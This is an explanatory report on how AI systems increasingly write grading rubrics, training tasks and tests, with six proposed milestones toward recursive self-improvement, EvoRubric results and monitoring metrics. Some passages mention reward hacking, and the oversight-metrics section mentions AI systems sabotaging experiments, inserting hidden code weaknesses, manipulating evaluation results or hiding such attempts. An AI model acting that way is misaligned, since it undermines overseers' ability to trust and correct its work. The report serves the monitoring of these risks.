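# Indicators that AI systems are improving themselves: AI-written grading, training tasks and tests

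## What does it mean for an AI system to shape its own training or testing?

A language model is a program that produces text. It gets its abilities from training, a long automatic process that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to make some outputs more likely and others less. The information that determines which outputs to favour is called the training signal. It may be a score, a label or the next word of a real document. After training, the developer tests what the model can do, which also requires someone or something to decide which answers are right.

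For most of the history of AI, people drove every step of training and testing, according to *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. AI models now do some of this work, such as scoring other models' answers and writing practice problems, sometimes with the answers included. At the extreme, a model would decide what counts as a good answer, train on its own judgments and take tests it had written. How close current systems are to that extreme depends partly on the facts and partly on the definition of "self-improvement", which people use to mean several different things.

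### One pass through training

Most AI companies publish little about how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models with *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The models are small, with at most 32 billion weights, and no longer new, but the order of their training stages is typical.

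Training begins with prediction. The model reads up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and guesses each next token, and the training process adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Nobody has to grade the guesses, because the text contains the answers. People do choose the text, and the team removed duplicates and repeated the documents it rated more highly. It then continued training on a smaller set of material rich in mathematics and code, and on long documents. These stages took about 47 of the 56 days that the 32-billion-weight model spent on its cluster of processors.

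The remaining nine days or so of training turned a text predictor into a model that answers questions. The model first imitated worked examples, then trained on pairs of answers, which pushed it towards the one marked as better. For this version of the model, the team took the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion weights and the rejected one from a sibling with 0.6 billion, assuming that the larger model would usually do better. The team asked nobody to compare the answers, so at this stage a rule about which model wrote the answer had already replaced a judgement of quality.

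Last came reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives scores, and training adjusts it towards the higher-scoring ones. Whatever turns an answer into a score is a grader: a person, a program, a proof checker or another model. In Olmo 3 the model writes a group of $G$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to the same prompt $x$, the grader gives each a score $r(x, y_i)$, and the calculation compares each score with the average of the group:

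$$A_i = r(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(x, y_j)$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If two of eight answers score 1 and six score 0, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing, so the team discarded such groups. Whoever picks the problems therefore has considerable influence over what the model can learn.

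The team assembled about 100,000 prompts and matched the grader to the kind of task.

| Task | Grader | What the grader checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Program | Whether the final answer equals a reference answer |
| Code | Program | Whether the code passes a set of test cases |
| Following instructions | Program | Whether the response meets every stated constraint |
| Chat with a reference answer | Another language model | Quality beside the reference, from 0 to 1 |
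| Open-ended chat | Another language model | Quality from 0 to 1, with nothing to compare against |

A verifier is a grader that decides whether an answer is correct, either by running a check or by reasoning about the answer. For several of the code datasets, a model had rewritten the problem, produced a solution and written the test cases, so the verifier for code is less mechanical than it looks. The team kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests that the solution failed. This checks whether the model's solution and tests agree, which is weaker than checking whether either is right.

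Before release, the developer tests the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. A benchmark score means little if the model has practised on the problems, so the team searched its post-training data for overlaps and removed any example that contained at least half of a test item's eight-token sequences. This is a step towards a held-out test, which is one where neither the problems nor the grader played any part in training.

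Four decisions in this sequence determine what counts as good: which problems the model trains on, what the reference answers are, what does the grading, and which tests the model takes before release. People at the Allen Institute made all four decisions but delegated parts of the first three. In addition to delegating the coding problems and the chat grading, they had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, extract some of the reference answers.

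### Why grading is the scarce part

A capable model can generate millions of attempted answers, but judging them reliably is much harder, and how hard depends on the task. A program can quickly check a sum or a piece of code if it has a reference answer or a good set of tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that this is why reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has often concentrated on mathematics and coding.

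An essay has no reference answer. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), on training models to give feedback on essays, points out that no single yes-or-no rule captures whether the feedback is good. Developers can ask people which of two responses they prefer, but preferences are subjective, and training on them can lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The usual remedy is a rubric, a written list of criteria, often weighted, that a grader uses to score an answer. Typically, another model judges each criterion and a simple formula combines the results. This extends reinforcement learning to essays and reports, but the training then depends on how well the other model judges. A research plan is even harder to grade, because its merit may only become clear after someone has spent months carrying it out.

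Current models mix these methods. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an openly released model, describes using fixed rules to grade code and logic, model verifiers for science and mathematics, and a model judge where no answer can be verified. Grading by a model sometimes works better than a fixed program. In the developers' trial over 450 training steps, the model verifiers beat a standard answer-matching program by 2.0% on average.

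Frontier problems, at the far end, are those that experts cannot yet solve or whose proposed solutions they cannot quickly check. They have no reference answer, and the people who would normally grade the work may not know how. Mathematics is the most favourable case because a computer can check a proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes Lean, a proof assistant in which the author writes a proof as code and the computer checks that every step follows the rules of logic. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses Lean to grade attempts at unsolved conjectures, where the model must prove either the conjecture or its negation. Lean checks only the proof, so someone else must judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, though reading the statement is far less work than reading the proof. In one project in kinetic theory, a human reviewer caught a statement that was true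 only for a trivial reason.

Recent events show how much judging people still have to do. In May 2026 mathematicians examined a counterexample, found by an OpenAI model, to the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the mathematician W. T. Gowers called this the first open problem, famous at least in his circles, that AI had solved without human help beyond training the model and posing the problem. People then checked, shortened and improved the argument. In August OpenAI published ten more results, each with a Lean formalisation. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) recounts that one of them, a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, was still in dispute four weeks later, because checking the steps automatically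 had not settled what the mathematical community should accept.

Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose are more exposed to grading errors. The developers of OSVerify, an AI verifier for such proofs, report in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) that it found a real mistake in each of eleven papers that OpenAI's internal models had passed. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the papers' main conclusions still held after correction. The notes also describe a worse case, in which one AI system drafted a proof of another conjecture and a second reviewed it, but OSVerify found a major error. After a repair, three more AI reviews found no errors, but OSVerify then found one that broke the proof. If any of those three reviews had been the grader in training, it would have rewarded an invalid proof.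 These results list only the errors OSVerify caught, so they don't show how many it missed.

### Four things that look alike

Suppose a developer asks its model to prove a conjecture that has been open for fifty years. Depending on who does what and what happens next, this could be an example of any of four things that discussions of self-improvement conflate.

The most familiar case is a model that helps people write code. For example, a model might write the software that launches thousands of proof attempts and fix a bug that crashes half of them, while people choose the conjecture and decide which attempts count as proofs. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says the eightfold increase almost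 certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Neither figure shows who decides what counts as good work.

In one Anthropic study, a group of Claude agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, though the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

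A model that supplies its own training signal takes over that last job. In the example, the model or a copy of it reads and scores the attempted proofs without a mathematician checking them, and training uses the scores to change the model's weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a similar arrangement for tasks that are hard to verify. The network being trained also acts as the grader, using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves it in both roles. The process still relies on people, since DeepSeek's staff curated the rubric data and used a small set of human annotations. Supplying its own signal also does not guarantee that a model will improve. If it keeps accepting the same kind of flawed step, training on its own scores will make it produce more of them.

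Using an AI system's verdicts to pick out a good proof does not change the model unless someone later trains on those verdicts. For example, OSVerify's developers paired it with an AI problem-solver, and its verdicts guided the search for proofs of three previously open statements. Experts later confirmed the proofs.

Progress has sped up if each new model from the developer settles harder conjectures and the improvements arrive sooner than the earlier trend would predict. AI grading might be the cause, but so might more chips or better data. AI systems can also take over the grading without changing the pace, if computing power was the limit. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines automated AI research and development as any use of AI that accelerates progress.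 It is more useful to define it only as AI systems doing work that people used to do in developing AI, and to measure the speed of progress separately. The workshop's participants agreed that AI companies were already using their models for such work, but disagreed widely about whether progress would accelerate or level off.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to make a better successor, which is then better at making the next one. For the conjecture, this would mean that the model's scores train a successor that both proves more theorems and judges proofs more accurately, and that the successor's better judging then improves the following model further. Without that second round, the process is ordinary training with an automated grader. Anthropic uses the term more strictly, for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and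 writes that "we are not there yet". Under the looser definition, the process can be present to a degree, so people can disagree about whether it has begun at a given laboratory.

The worry goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces that concept to Good's paper. Good started with a machine already superior to people, so he did not need to ask how it would tell a better design from a worse one. That question is unavoidable for present systems because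 they improve by training on scores.

An indicator is evidence about whether AI systems are doing the work of AI development, such as who wrote the grading for a training run, or about the results of that work, such as how fast models improve. A capability-based tripwire is a level of tested ability, set in advance, at which a developer must take a specified step. Toner and colleagues note that several companies' safety frameworks already treat the ability to automate AI research as a trigger for stronger safety and security measures.

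## Which observable milestones would show that it is happening?

If a developer gradually hands the judging of answers to AI systems, it leaves traces, such as a rubric whose edit history lists a model as the author, or an AI verdict dated before any expert had reached one. The six milestones below are ordered from the weakest sign to the strongest. The order is this report's own, and no published scale ranks them.

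1. A model applies criteria that people wrote.
2. A model writes the criteria for problems that people chose, and training on them works at least as well as training on human criteria.
3. A model writes both the problems and the checks on the answers.
4. Independent evidence later confirms a model's grading of frontier problems.
5. A developer trains a leading model mainly on grading that no person reviewed.
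6. The model trained that way writes better grading than its predecessor, and the gain recurs in the next generation.

A milestone is stronger evidence when more of the judging has moved from people to AI systems, and when the event is harder to explain in a more ordinary way. A developer could pass the milestones out of order, for example by training a model mainly on unreviewed AI grading before anyone had confirmed that such grading was right. That would be more worrying than passing them in the order listed.

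### Criteria, problems and checks

To establish the first milestone, an observer needs a description of training that shows a model was the grader and includes the criteria its developers gave it. Anyone can check this where a developer publishes its methods, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. Toner and colleagues report that developers already use models as judges at massive scale, including to filter training data and to grade solutions. A model judge that scores only finished models, for instance to fill in a benchmark table, does not meet this milestone, because its scores are never used to train the model under test.

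Even within this milestone, how much of the judging people do varies a lot. Doctors who write twelve weighted criteria for a medical question have done most of the judging before the model reads any answers. A developer that tells a model to rate quality from 0 to 1 leaves nearly all of it to the model. An outsider therefore needs to know how the instructions are worded as well as whether a model did the scoring.

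Once a model writes the grading criteria itself, researchers need an experiment to find out whether they are any good. They can train two copies of a model on the same problems for the same number of steps, scoring one with rubrics written by experts and the other with rubrics written by a model. They can then compare the two copies using human judges or a held-out test. University groups can run such experiments on openly released models and publish everything. Only a leading company, and any auditor it lets in, can see what it does in its own training runs.

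Two ordinary events look much like this second milestone. In the first, a model turns an expert's notes into a rubric, or extracts criteria from an expert's answer, so the judgement is still the expert's. In the second, the human rubrics used for comparison are poor because hurried contractors wrote them, so matching them is weak evidence.

For the third milestone, an auditor would search the training tasks and their edit history for problems that a model wrote from scratch, along with the tests or reference answers used to score them. Human-written problems with only the numbers changed don't count, however many there are. Outsiders can do this check only for the few models whose developers release their training data.

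It is hard to tell from a count of AI-written tasks how much of the judging AI now does. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a leading AI company said he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made alone. An environment is a task together with the software in which a model attempts it. The figure doesn't show who chose the subjects or who decided that the checks were sound. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, interviewed 18 people who build or use such environments, and they said that preventing reward hacking takes extensive reworking of both environments and tasks. If people do that reworking, a count of AI-written tasks exaggerates AI's share of the judging.

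Programmers' everyday use of AI to write tests could also be mistaken for this milestone. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reports that most of the people he meets at leading laboratories now code entirely through AI systems, and increasingly have those systems write the tests and check the code too. These tests help catch bugs in software. They become part of a training signal only if the developer also uses them to score a model's answers during training.

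### Confirmation from outside

The fourth milestone is stronger because it requires the model to correctly judge answers that nobody could grade at the time, whereas a model can write any number of problems and checks without being right. The evidence would be a dated list of the model's verdicts on attempted solutions, followed by a ruling on those solutions from experts, a proof checker or an experiment, made without the model's involvement.

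The list has to include rejections. Suppose a model grades 100 attempted proofs, of which 90 are sound, and accepts them all. Experts will confirm 90% of its verdicts, although it has not distinguished sound proofs from unsound ones at all. Now suppose only 10 of the 100 are sound, and the model accepts 9 of those and 3 unsound ones. It is right about 96 of the 100, but a grader that rejected everything would have been right about 90. The figures that matter are the model's acceptance rates for each kind of proof, which are 9 of 10 for sound proofs and only 3 of 90 for unsound ones.

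In mathematics, any competent reader can check a published proof, so the public can confirm the grader's verdict on it. But only the developer has the complete list of verdicts, and publishing ten successes out of an unknown number of attempts shows little about the grader. Depositing the verdicts with an auditor beforehand would solve this.

Most news of AI systems solving open problems is not evidence for this milestone. A model's proof doesn't count if mathematicians judged it correct, or if it was a formal proof checked mechanically by Lean, because an AI didn't do the grading. Agreement between two AI graders isn't independent confirmation, because they may share blind spots. Three AI reviews passed the flawed proof that OSVerify caught.

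### Training on unreviewed grading

The fifth milestone concerns what a developer does with a grader, whether or not anyone has confirmed that it works. "Mainly" needs a unit. Text prediction needs no grader, so a sensible measure counts only the answers scored during reinforcement learning:

$$u = \frac{\text{scored answers whose criteria and checks no person reviewed}}{\text{all scored answers}}$$

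A leading model with $u$ above one half would meet the milestone. Ordinary automation is the obvious source of false alarms. A program can score millions of arithmetic answers overnight without anyone checking the scores, but those answers do not count towards the numerator because people wrote and reviewed the program.

"Reviewed" is harder to define. A developer that reads 200 rubrics out of a million might describe the whole set as reviewed, so the claim means little without the sampling rate. People may also approve criteria they don't understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) discusses the idea of a critical threshold of human understanding, below which oversight becomes meaningless. Someone who approves a rubric for a frontier problem could easily understand too little to meet that threshold.

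Only the developer can see the records needed to calculate $u$, unless it admits an auditor. Anthropic did something similar in 2026, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining its internal data to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR could see internal test scores and data on how the company trains its models, and could interview the people who build them. But in the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind one central estimate, including most of the evidence that METR had found most convincing. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, criticizes this, noting that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. An audit of grading would probably face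 similar redactions, since companies would want to keep a good way to grade hard problems from their competitors.

### A gain that carries over

The sixth milestone takes at least three generations of models. Let $q(M)$ be the share of answers that a model $M$'s grading marks correctly, on a held-out set of problems that experts have already settled. A developer trains $M_1$ on grading by $M_0$, and then trains $M_2$ on grading by $M_1$. The milestone requires

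$$q(M_1) > q(M_0) \quad \text{and} \quad q(M_2) > q(M_1).$$

These inequalities are necessary but not enough, because a newer model usually has more computing power and better data behind it, and might grade better regardless of what supplied its training signal. To separate the causes, the developer could train a comparison model $M_2'$ exactly like $M_2$, but with the old grading from $M_0$. The improved grading then contributes $q(M_2) - q(M_2')$. With invented figures, if the three generations score 70%, 78% and 84% but the comparison model scores 83%, the better grading accounts for one point of the last six-point gain.

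Training a leading model twice would be very expensive, so a developer would more likely make the comparison with smaller models and hope the result carried over to larger ones. An auditor could hold the test problems and inspect the records, but could not afford to repeat the work. The public would see only a series of improving models, whether or not the milestone had been reached.

Some accounts of self-improvement end with a different milestone. Anthropic describes a sequence that starts with chatbots that supply snippets of code, followed by agents that write whole files and then agents that delegate hours of work to other agents. The last stage, "closing the loop", is a possible future one in which agents build and train models themselves. These stages track who does the work. A laboratory could pass the sixth milestone while its staff still launched every training run by hand, and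 agents could build one successor after another without any improvement in the grading.

### The metrics that Chan and colleagues propose

Most proposals for monitoring cover AI research as a whole rather than grading in particular. The most detailed are in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes 14 metrics relevant to how far AI research and development has been automated, how automation affects the pace of progress, and whether people still understand and control the work. Several metrics serve more than one of these purposes.

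The largest group of indicators tracks the extent of automation. It includes tests of AI systems on research tasks and experiments that compare AI systems alone, people alone and mixed teams. The rest would come from inside companies: staff surveys, AI's role in major decisions, how researchers use their time, the number of researchers, how computing power is divided between activities, computing's share of spending, and lists of what AI systems may do without approval.

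The spending metric is the simplest to calculate. Economists call equipment capital, as opposed to labour, and the capital share of research spending is

$$\frac{\text{computing costs for R\&D}}{\text{total R\&D spending on labour, computing and everything else}} \times 100.$$

Computing's share of research spending should rise as AI systems take over work from people, because money would move from salaries to computing. Companies already keep the accounts, so reporting the share would take little effort. If a company spends $600 million on computing for research, $300 million on staff and $100 million on other things, the share is 60%. But if it doubled its computing budget for one larger training run, the share would rise to 75% even though AI had taken over no more tasks. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and add that waste or changes in the price of computing would also move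 the figure. They suggest reading it alongside figures on how the company divides its computing power, which can separate spending on training from spending on running AI agents.

Tracking how researchers spend their time gives a more direct view of their daily work. Software would monitor what is on a researcher's screen and sort the activity into traditional categories, such as writing code, designing experiments and reading papers, and AI-related ones, such as instructing a coding assistant or reviewing its output. The company would report the mean and median share of time spent in each category. Chan and colleagues would regard a shift from the traditional activities to the AI-related ones as strong evidence of automation. The time spent on review also shows how much checking people do. However, the software would miss thinking done away from the screen and couldn't distinguish careful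 review from cursory review. Staff may also object to the surveillance, and a change in company priorities could shift the figures without any change in automation.

The main metric for the effect on progress is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed test score. If a developer needs half as much this year as last year, efficiency has doubled. This measures the speed of progress but does not identify the cause, which may be a better algorithm, better data or greater scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the network design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs about thirty times larger. A company that only trained bigger models could therefore appear to have come up with better ideas.

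Staff surveys could add researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up, and could show whether safety teams gain as much as capabilities teams. They are cheap to run but provide weak evidence. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, among other things, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

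Chan and colleagues base their oversight metrics on the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. A company could estimate its ability to detect problems by instructing a model to sabotage research in a sealed-off copy of its systems, then counting how often its safeguards catch the sabotage. It could also test models for a tendency to deceive, and sample AI-written code and analyses to record how many have defects, how serious the defects are, and whether anyone had reviewed the work first.

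Another oversight metric is the number of real incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert the research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, inserting a hidden weakness into code, or manipulating evaluation results. For each incident, the company would record what the system tried to do and when, which model and task were involved, how much freedom the model had, how staff discovered the attempt, and how much damage it did or could have done. The company would also assess why the incident happened, since what looks like sabotage may result from a misunderstood instruction. A rising count would mean that the company needs more oversight, even if it had stopped every attempt. A low count is harder to interpret because systems may have hidden some attempts.

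Chan and colleagues caution that many of the metrics would show automation only after it has happened. They also warn that companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A single task that only people can do, such as setting the direction of research, could hold back progress while every other measure looked high. Automating that task would barely change the figures, though it might speed up progress enormously. They suggest that outside organisations corroborate the results and that companies report the most sensitive metrics to governments in confidence. Outsiders could start by estimating two of the metrics, the number of researchers and the division of computing power, from public sources.

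### The CSET workshop and its warning

Toner and colleagues report on a workshop held in July 2025, before the work of Chan and colleagues. Participants proposed three groups of indicators, and the report marks some as especially easy to collect and some as especially valuable.

The first group covers broad abilities that AI systems would need before they could take over research: completing tasks that take people a long time, handling "messy" tasks whose aims are vague or whose success is hard to measure, and learning new facts and skills on the job. All three count as valuable, but only task length counts as easy to measure, because METR already measures it.

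The second group consists of tests of research skills, ordered from lowest to highest level: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. Toner and colleagues knew of no tests for the last two, and they point out that evidence about those skills may arrive only shortly before full automation. As a partial substitute, they suggest watching how quickly AI systems progress from one level to the next.

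The third group of indicators covers what happens inside companies. The report rates measurements of the pace of research and the impressions of researchers as both easy to collect and valuable. It rates the size of the tasks that staff delegate to AI as valuable but harder to collect. One suggested way to gauge this is to ask for what fraction of improvements an AI system would deserve to be first author. The gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one is rated as easy to collect, and it matters to outside observers. METR's estimate for Anthropic, for example, drew on test scores that included those of three internal models better than any the public had seen.

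Toner and colleagues warn, however, that such milestones may not settle the dispute between experts who expect explosive progress and those who expect a plateau, because each side can explain away evidence against its view. At the time of the workshop, AI models were bad at operating a mouse and keyboard. An expert who expected slow progress could take that as a sign of limited general intelligence, while one who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and predict a rapid catch-up. When AI systems automate a growing share of tasks, one side expects each gain to speed up the next. The other replies that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and assess, so rapid progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

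Grading is central to that last argument, because the tasks left over would be the ones that are hard to assess. A well-documented record of AI systems correctly grading work on frontier problems would count against the claim that they can improve only where checking is easy. Pessimists could still point to a shortage of computing power or to some other task that is hard to automate. But such a record would bear on the disagreement more directly than another rise in the share of code that AI systems write.

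### Which proposals would register AI-written grading?

Many of the proposed measures would hardly change if a company replaced expert-written rubrics with model-written ones over a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for example, recommends tracking the share of code changes and experiments that AI agents complete, along with broader measures of the pace of progress. A rubric may not appear in the code, and if it does, adding it counts no more than fixing a bug.

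A finer list of tasks would help. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is named after a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. The paper divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and at 4 it does most of the task while a person supervises and approves the result. Epoch AI admits that the ratings are subjective and that a list based on human research would miss AI systems that made progress in a quite different way.

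A list like this could give the writing of grading criteria its own row, but an average would hide it. With sixty equally weighted tasks, moving one from 0 to 5 raises the average by only 0.08. Anthropic has adopted the scale for its own index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it bases the index on internal work records such as Slack messages. Even an accurate company-wide percentage can't show whether AI took over routine coding or the decision about what counts as a good answer.

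| Proposed measure | Would it register a switch to AI-written grading? |
| --- | --- |
| Capital share of spending (Chan and colleagues) | Hardly, because rubrics probably account for a small part of the budget |
| Researchers' use of time (Chan and colleagues) | Only if writing criteria and tests has its own category |
| Defects in AI-written work (Chan and colleagues) | Yes, if the company samples rubrics and checks as well as code |
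| Subversion incidents (Chan and colleagues) | Only where a model rigs the grading, and not where it writes a poor rubric in good faith |
| Permission lists (Chan and colleagues) | Yes, if they cover the use of a new grader in training without human approval |
| Size of delegated tasks (Toner and colleagues) | Weakly, since a rubric can be a short task with large effects |
| Researchers' impressions (Toner and colleagues) | Yes, if someone asks about grading |
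| Ratings of individual tasks (Epoch AI) | Yes, if grading has its own row and the company publishes that row |

Permission lists come closest to measuring the fifth milestone, because they would show whether a company's rules allow it to train on unreviewed grading. Chan and colleagues caution that practice can differ from the formal rules, as when a company grants exceptions freely or gives approvals without much thought. An auditor would need to compare the list with a sample of real training runs.

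The fourth and sixth milestones require a measure of whether the grading is right, and the best starting point is a test of research judgement. Chan and colleagues describe an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. Testing both ideas on the benchmarks shows which prediction was correct without relying on the opinion of the model or the experts. If developers gave each new generation of models a fresh set of such pairs, whose results nobody yet knew, they could measure whether its judgement had improved.

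## How can an AI system write the grading for a problem at the edge of human knowledge?

A problem at the edge of human knowledge has no answer key, so a developer that wants to train a model on one needs another way to score attempted solutions. A model can write a rubric and mark answers against it. A model trained as a verifier can read a solution and look for mistakes. In mathematics, a program can check a proof written in a formal language. The experiments on rubrics and verifiers described here all use questions that experts can already answer, because otherwise the researchers could hardly tell whether the grading was good.

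### From a list of criteria to a training update

Rubric grading starts with a model that reads the question and drafts a list of criteria, giving each a weight for its importance. Another model, the judge, then reads an answer and decides which criteria it meets. The score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_K s_K}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K}$$

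Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the answer $y$ to the question $x$ meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the weighted sum in the top line as the basic form of a rubric reward. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is.

Suppose the question is why a new material conducts electricity without resistance at a higher temperature than existing theory allows. A model drafts four criteria for the explanation: it fits the published measurements (weight 5), predicts something a laboratory could test (weight 3), identifies which assumption in the existing theory fails (weight 2), and defines its symbols (weight 1). An answer that meets the first and third criteria scores $(5+2)/(5+3+2+1) = 7/11$, or 0.64.

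That score has no effect until training compares it with the scores of other answers to the same question. Olmo 3's training subtracted the group's average from each score. The two rubric experiments below also divide by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, a measure of how spread out the scores are:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

With four answers, the average $\mu$ is 0.59 and $\sigma$ is 0.21.

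| Answer | Weights of the criteria it meets | Score $r_i$ | Update $A_i$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5, 2 | 0.64 | +0.22 |
| B | 5, 3, 2 | 0.91 | +1.53 |
| C | 3, 1 | 0.36 | −1.09 |
| D | 5 | 0.45 | −0.65 |

Training makes answer B much more likely and answer A slightly more likely, and pushes the model away from C and D.

Whoever sets the weights strongly influences this result. If all four criteria counted equally, A and C would both score 0.5, the group's average, so training would make neither answer more or less likely, even though only one of them fits the measurements. A criterion that all four answers meet has no effect, however important it is, because it adds the same amount to every score.

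The arithmetic does not test whether the criteria are right. If the published measurements turn out to be wrong, the rubric will have penalised answers that disagreed with them throughout training.

Training on a model's judgements is older than these methods. Shan and Shao credit Constitutional AI (2022), from Anthropic, with pioneering the use of written principles to guide a model's feedback. It applied the same principles to every question. Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024) had one model both answer questions and judge the answers over repeated rounds, so that its judging could improve along with its answers. Both belong to the first milestone, because people wrote the instructions for judging.

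### Criteria that change as the model learns

A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the model improves, because more and more of its criteria are met by every answer. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training a single model both to answer questions and to discover new criteria for judging the answers. The researchers, at the Chinese company Alibaba, used versions of the openly released Qwen3 model with 8 and 14 billion weights.

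Before training, the original model writes two to eight base criteria for each question, and these stay fixed. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers to a question.
2. It reads them beside the existing criteria and proposes four sets of new criteria, aimed at differences between the answers that the existing ones miss.
3. A frozen copy of the original model rejects criteria that are false, redundant or impossible to check.
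4. A larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, marks the answers against the criteria that remain.
5. Training updates the model in both of its roles.

The model's reward for answering depends on how well its answers score. Its reward for writing criteria depends on how many criteria survive the screening, how many distinguish between the eight answers, and how closely the scores from one set agree with the scores from the other sets. None of these measures compares a criterion with a known correct answer, and Guan and colleagues note that agreement between sets does not establish correctness.

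One example is a diabetic's question about how to store insulin. The base criteria rewarded an answer for saying that opened insulin generally keeps for up to 28 days at room temperature. In some of its answers, the model noted that one long-acting type keeps for up to 56 days, so it added a criterion that rewards giving the right period for each type. It found this criterion by comparing answers it could already produce. On a frontier problem, the model could not use this method to find a requirement that none of the eight answers touched on.

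For each model size, the researchers trained separate models for medicine, writing and science, each on 3,000 questions, and repeated each training run three times. They compared EvoRubric with two alternatives that used the same starting model and training questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which played no part in training, marked the results on five benchmarks using each benchmark's own criteria.

| Source of the criteria | Average score, 8-billion-weight model | Average score, 14-billion-weight model |
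| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 48.30 | 54.53 |
| Model-written and fixed | 52.90 | 59.05 |
| Revised during training by a separate, untrained model | 53.19 | 59.07 |
| EvoRubric | 56.28 | 61.13 |

Revising the criteria with an untrained model barely helped. Most of EvoRubric's advantage seems to come from training the model to write criteria. In one experiment, removing only this training lowered its score by 3.55 points on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-curated criteria.

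HealthBench also provides the comparison that the second milestone requires. With fixed criteria, the smaller model scored 41.83 after training on the experts' criteria and 38.89 after training on model-written ones, a clear advantage for the experts. When the model could add criteria during training, it scored 44.64 starting from the experts' list and 45.13 starting from its own. That half-point difference is smaller than the usual variation between training runs, so it is best treated as a tie. EvoRubric therefore reaches the second milestone, but only for small models and everyday medical questions. The researchers still contributed to the grading by writing the instructions that define an invalid criterion.

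Human checks of EvoRubric were less favorable than its benchmark results. Three annotators with experience of medical rubrics audited the criteria for 20 questions and judged 1.1% invalid after the first pass through the training data and 5.1% after the fourth. Without the frozen screener, the share rose from 12.1% to 39.1%. In a blind comparison of answers to 50 medical questions, the annotators preferred EvoRubric's answer overall on 48%, mainly because it was more concise and relevant, and preferred the answer from a model trained on GPT-4.1's criteria on 38%. EvoRubric had scored almost three points higher on HealthBench, but on factual correctness it won 42% of the comparisons and lost 44%. Its criteria apparently made the answers more concise and relevant but not more accurate.

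### Searching before writing the criteria

A model that writes criteria from memory tends to produce general ones, such as clarity and coherence. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that working out what a good answer must contain is itself a research problem. In their method, a model first searches for relevant facts, requirements and common mistakes, using what it finds to choose the next search. It then turns its notes into criteria that a judge can mark yes or no, each traceable to something the model found. The reward is the share of criteria met, with every criterion weighted equally.

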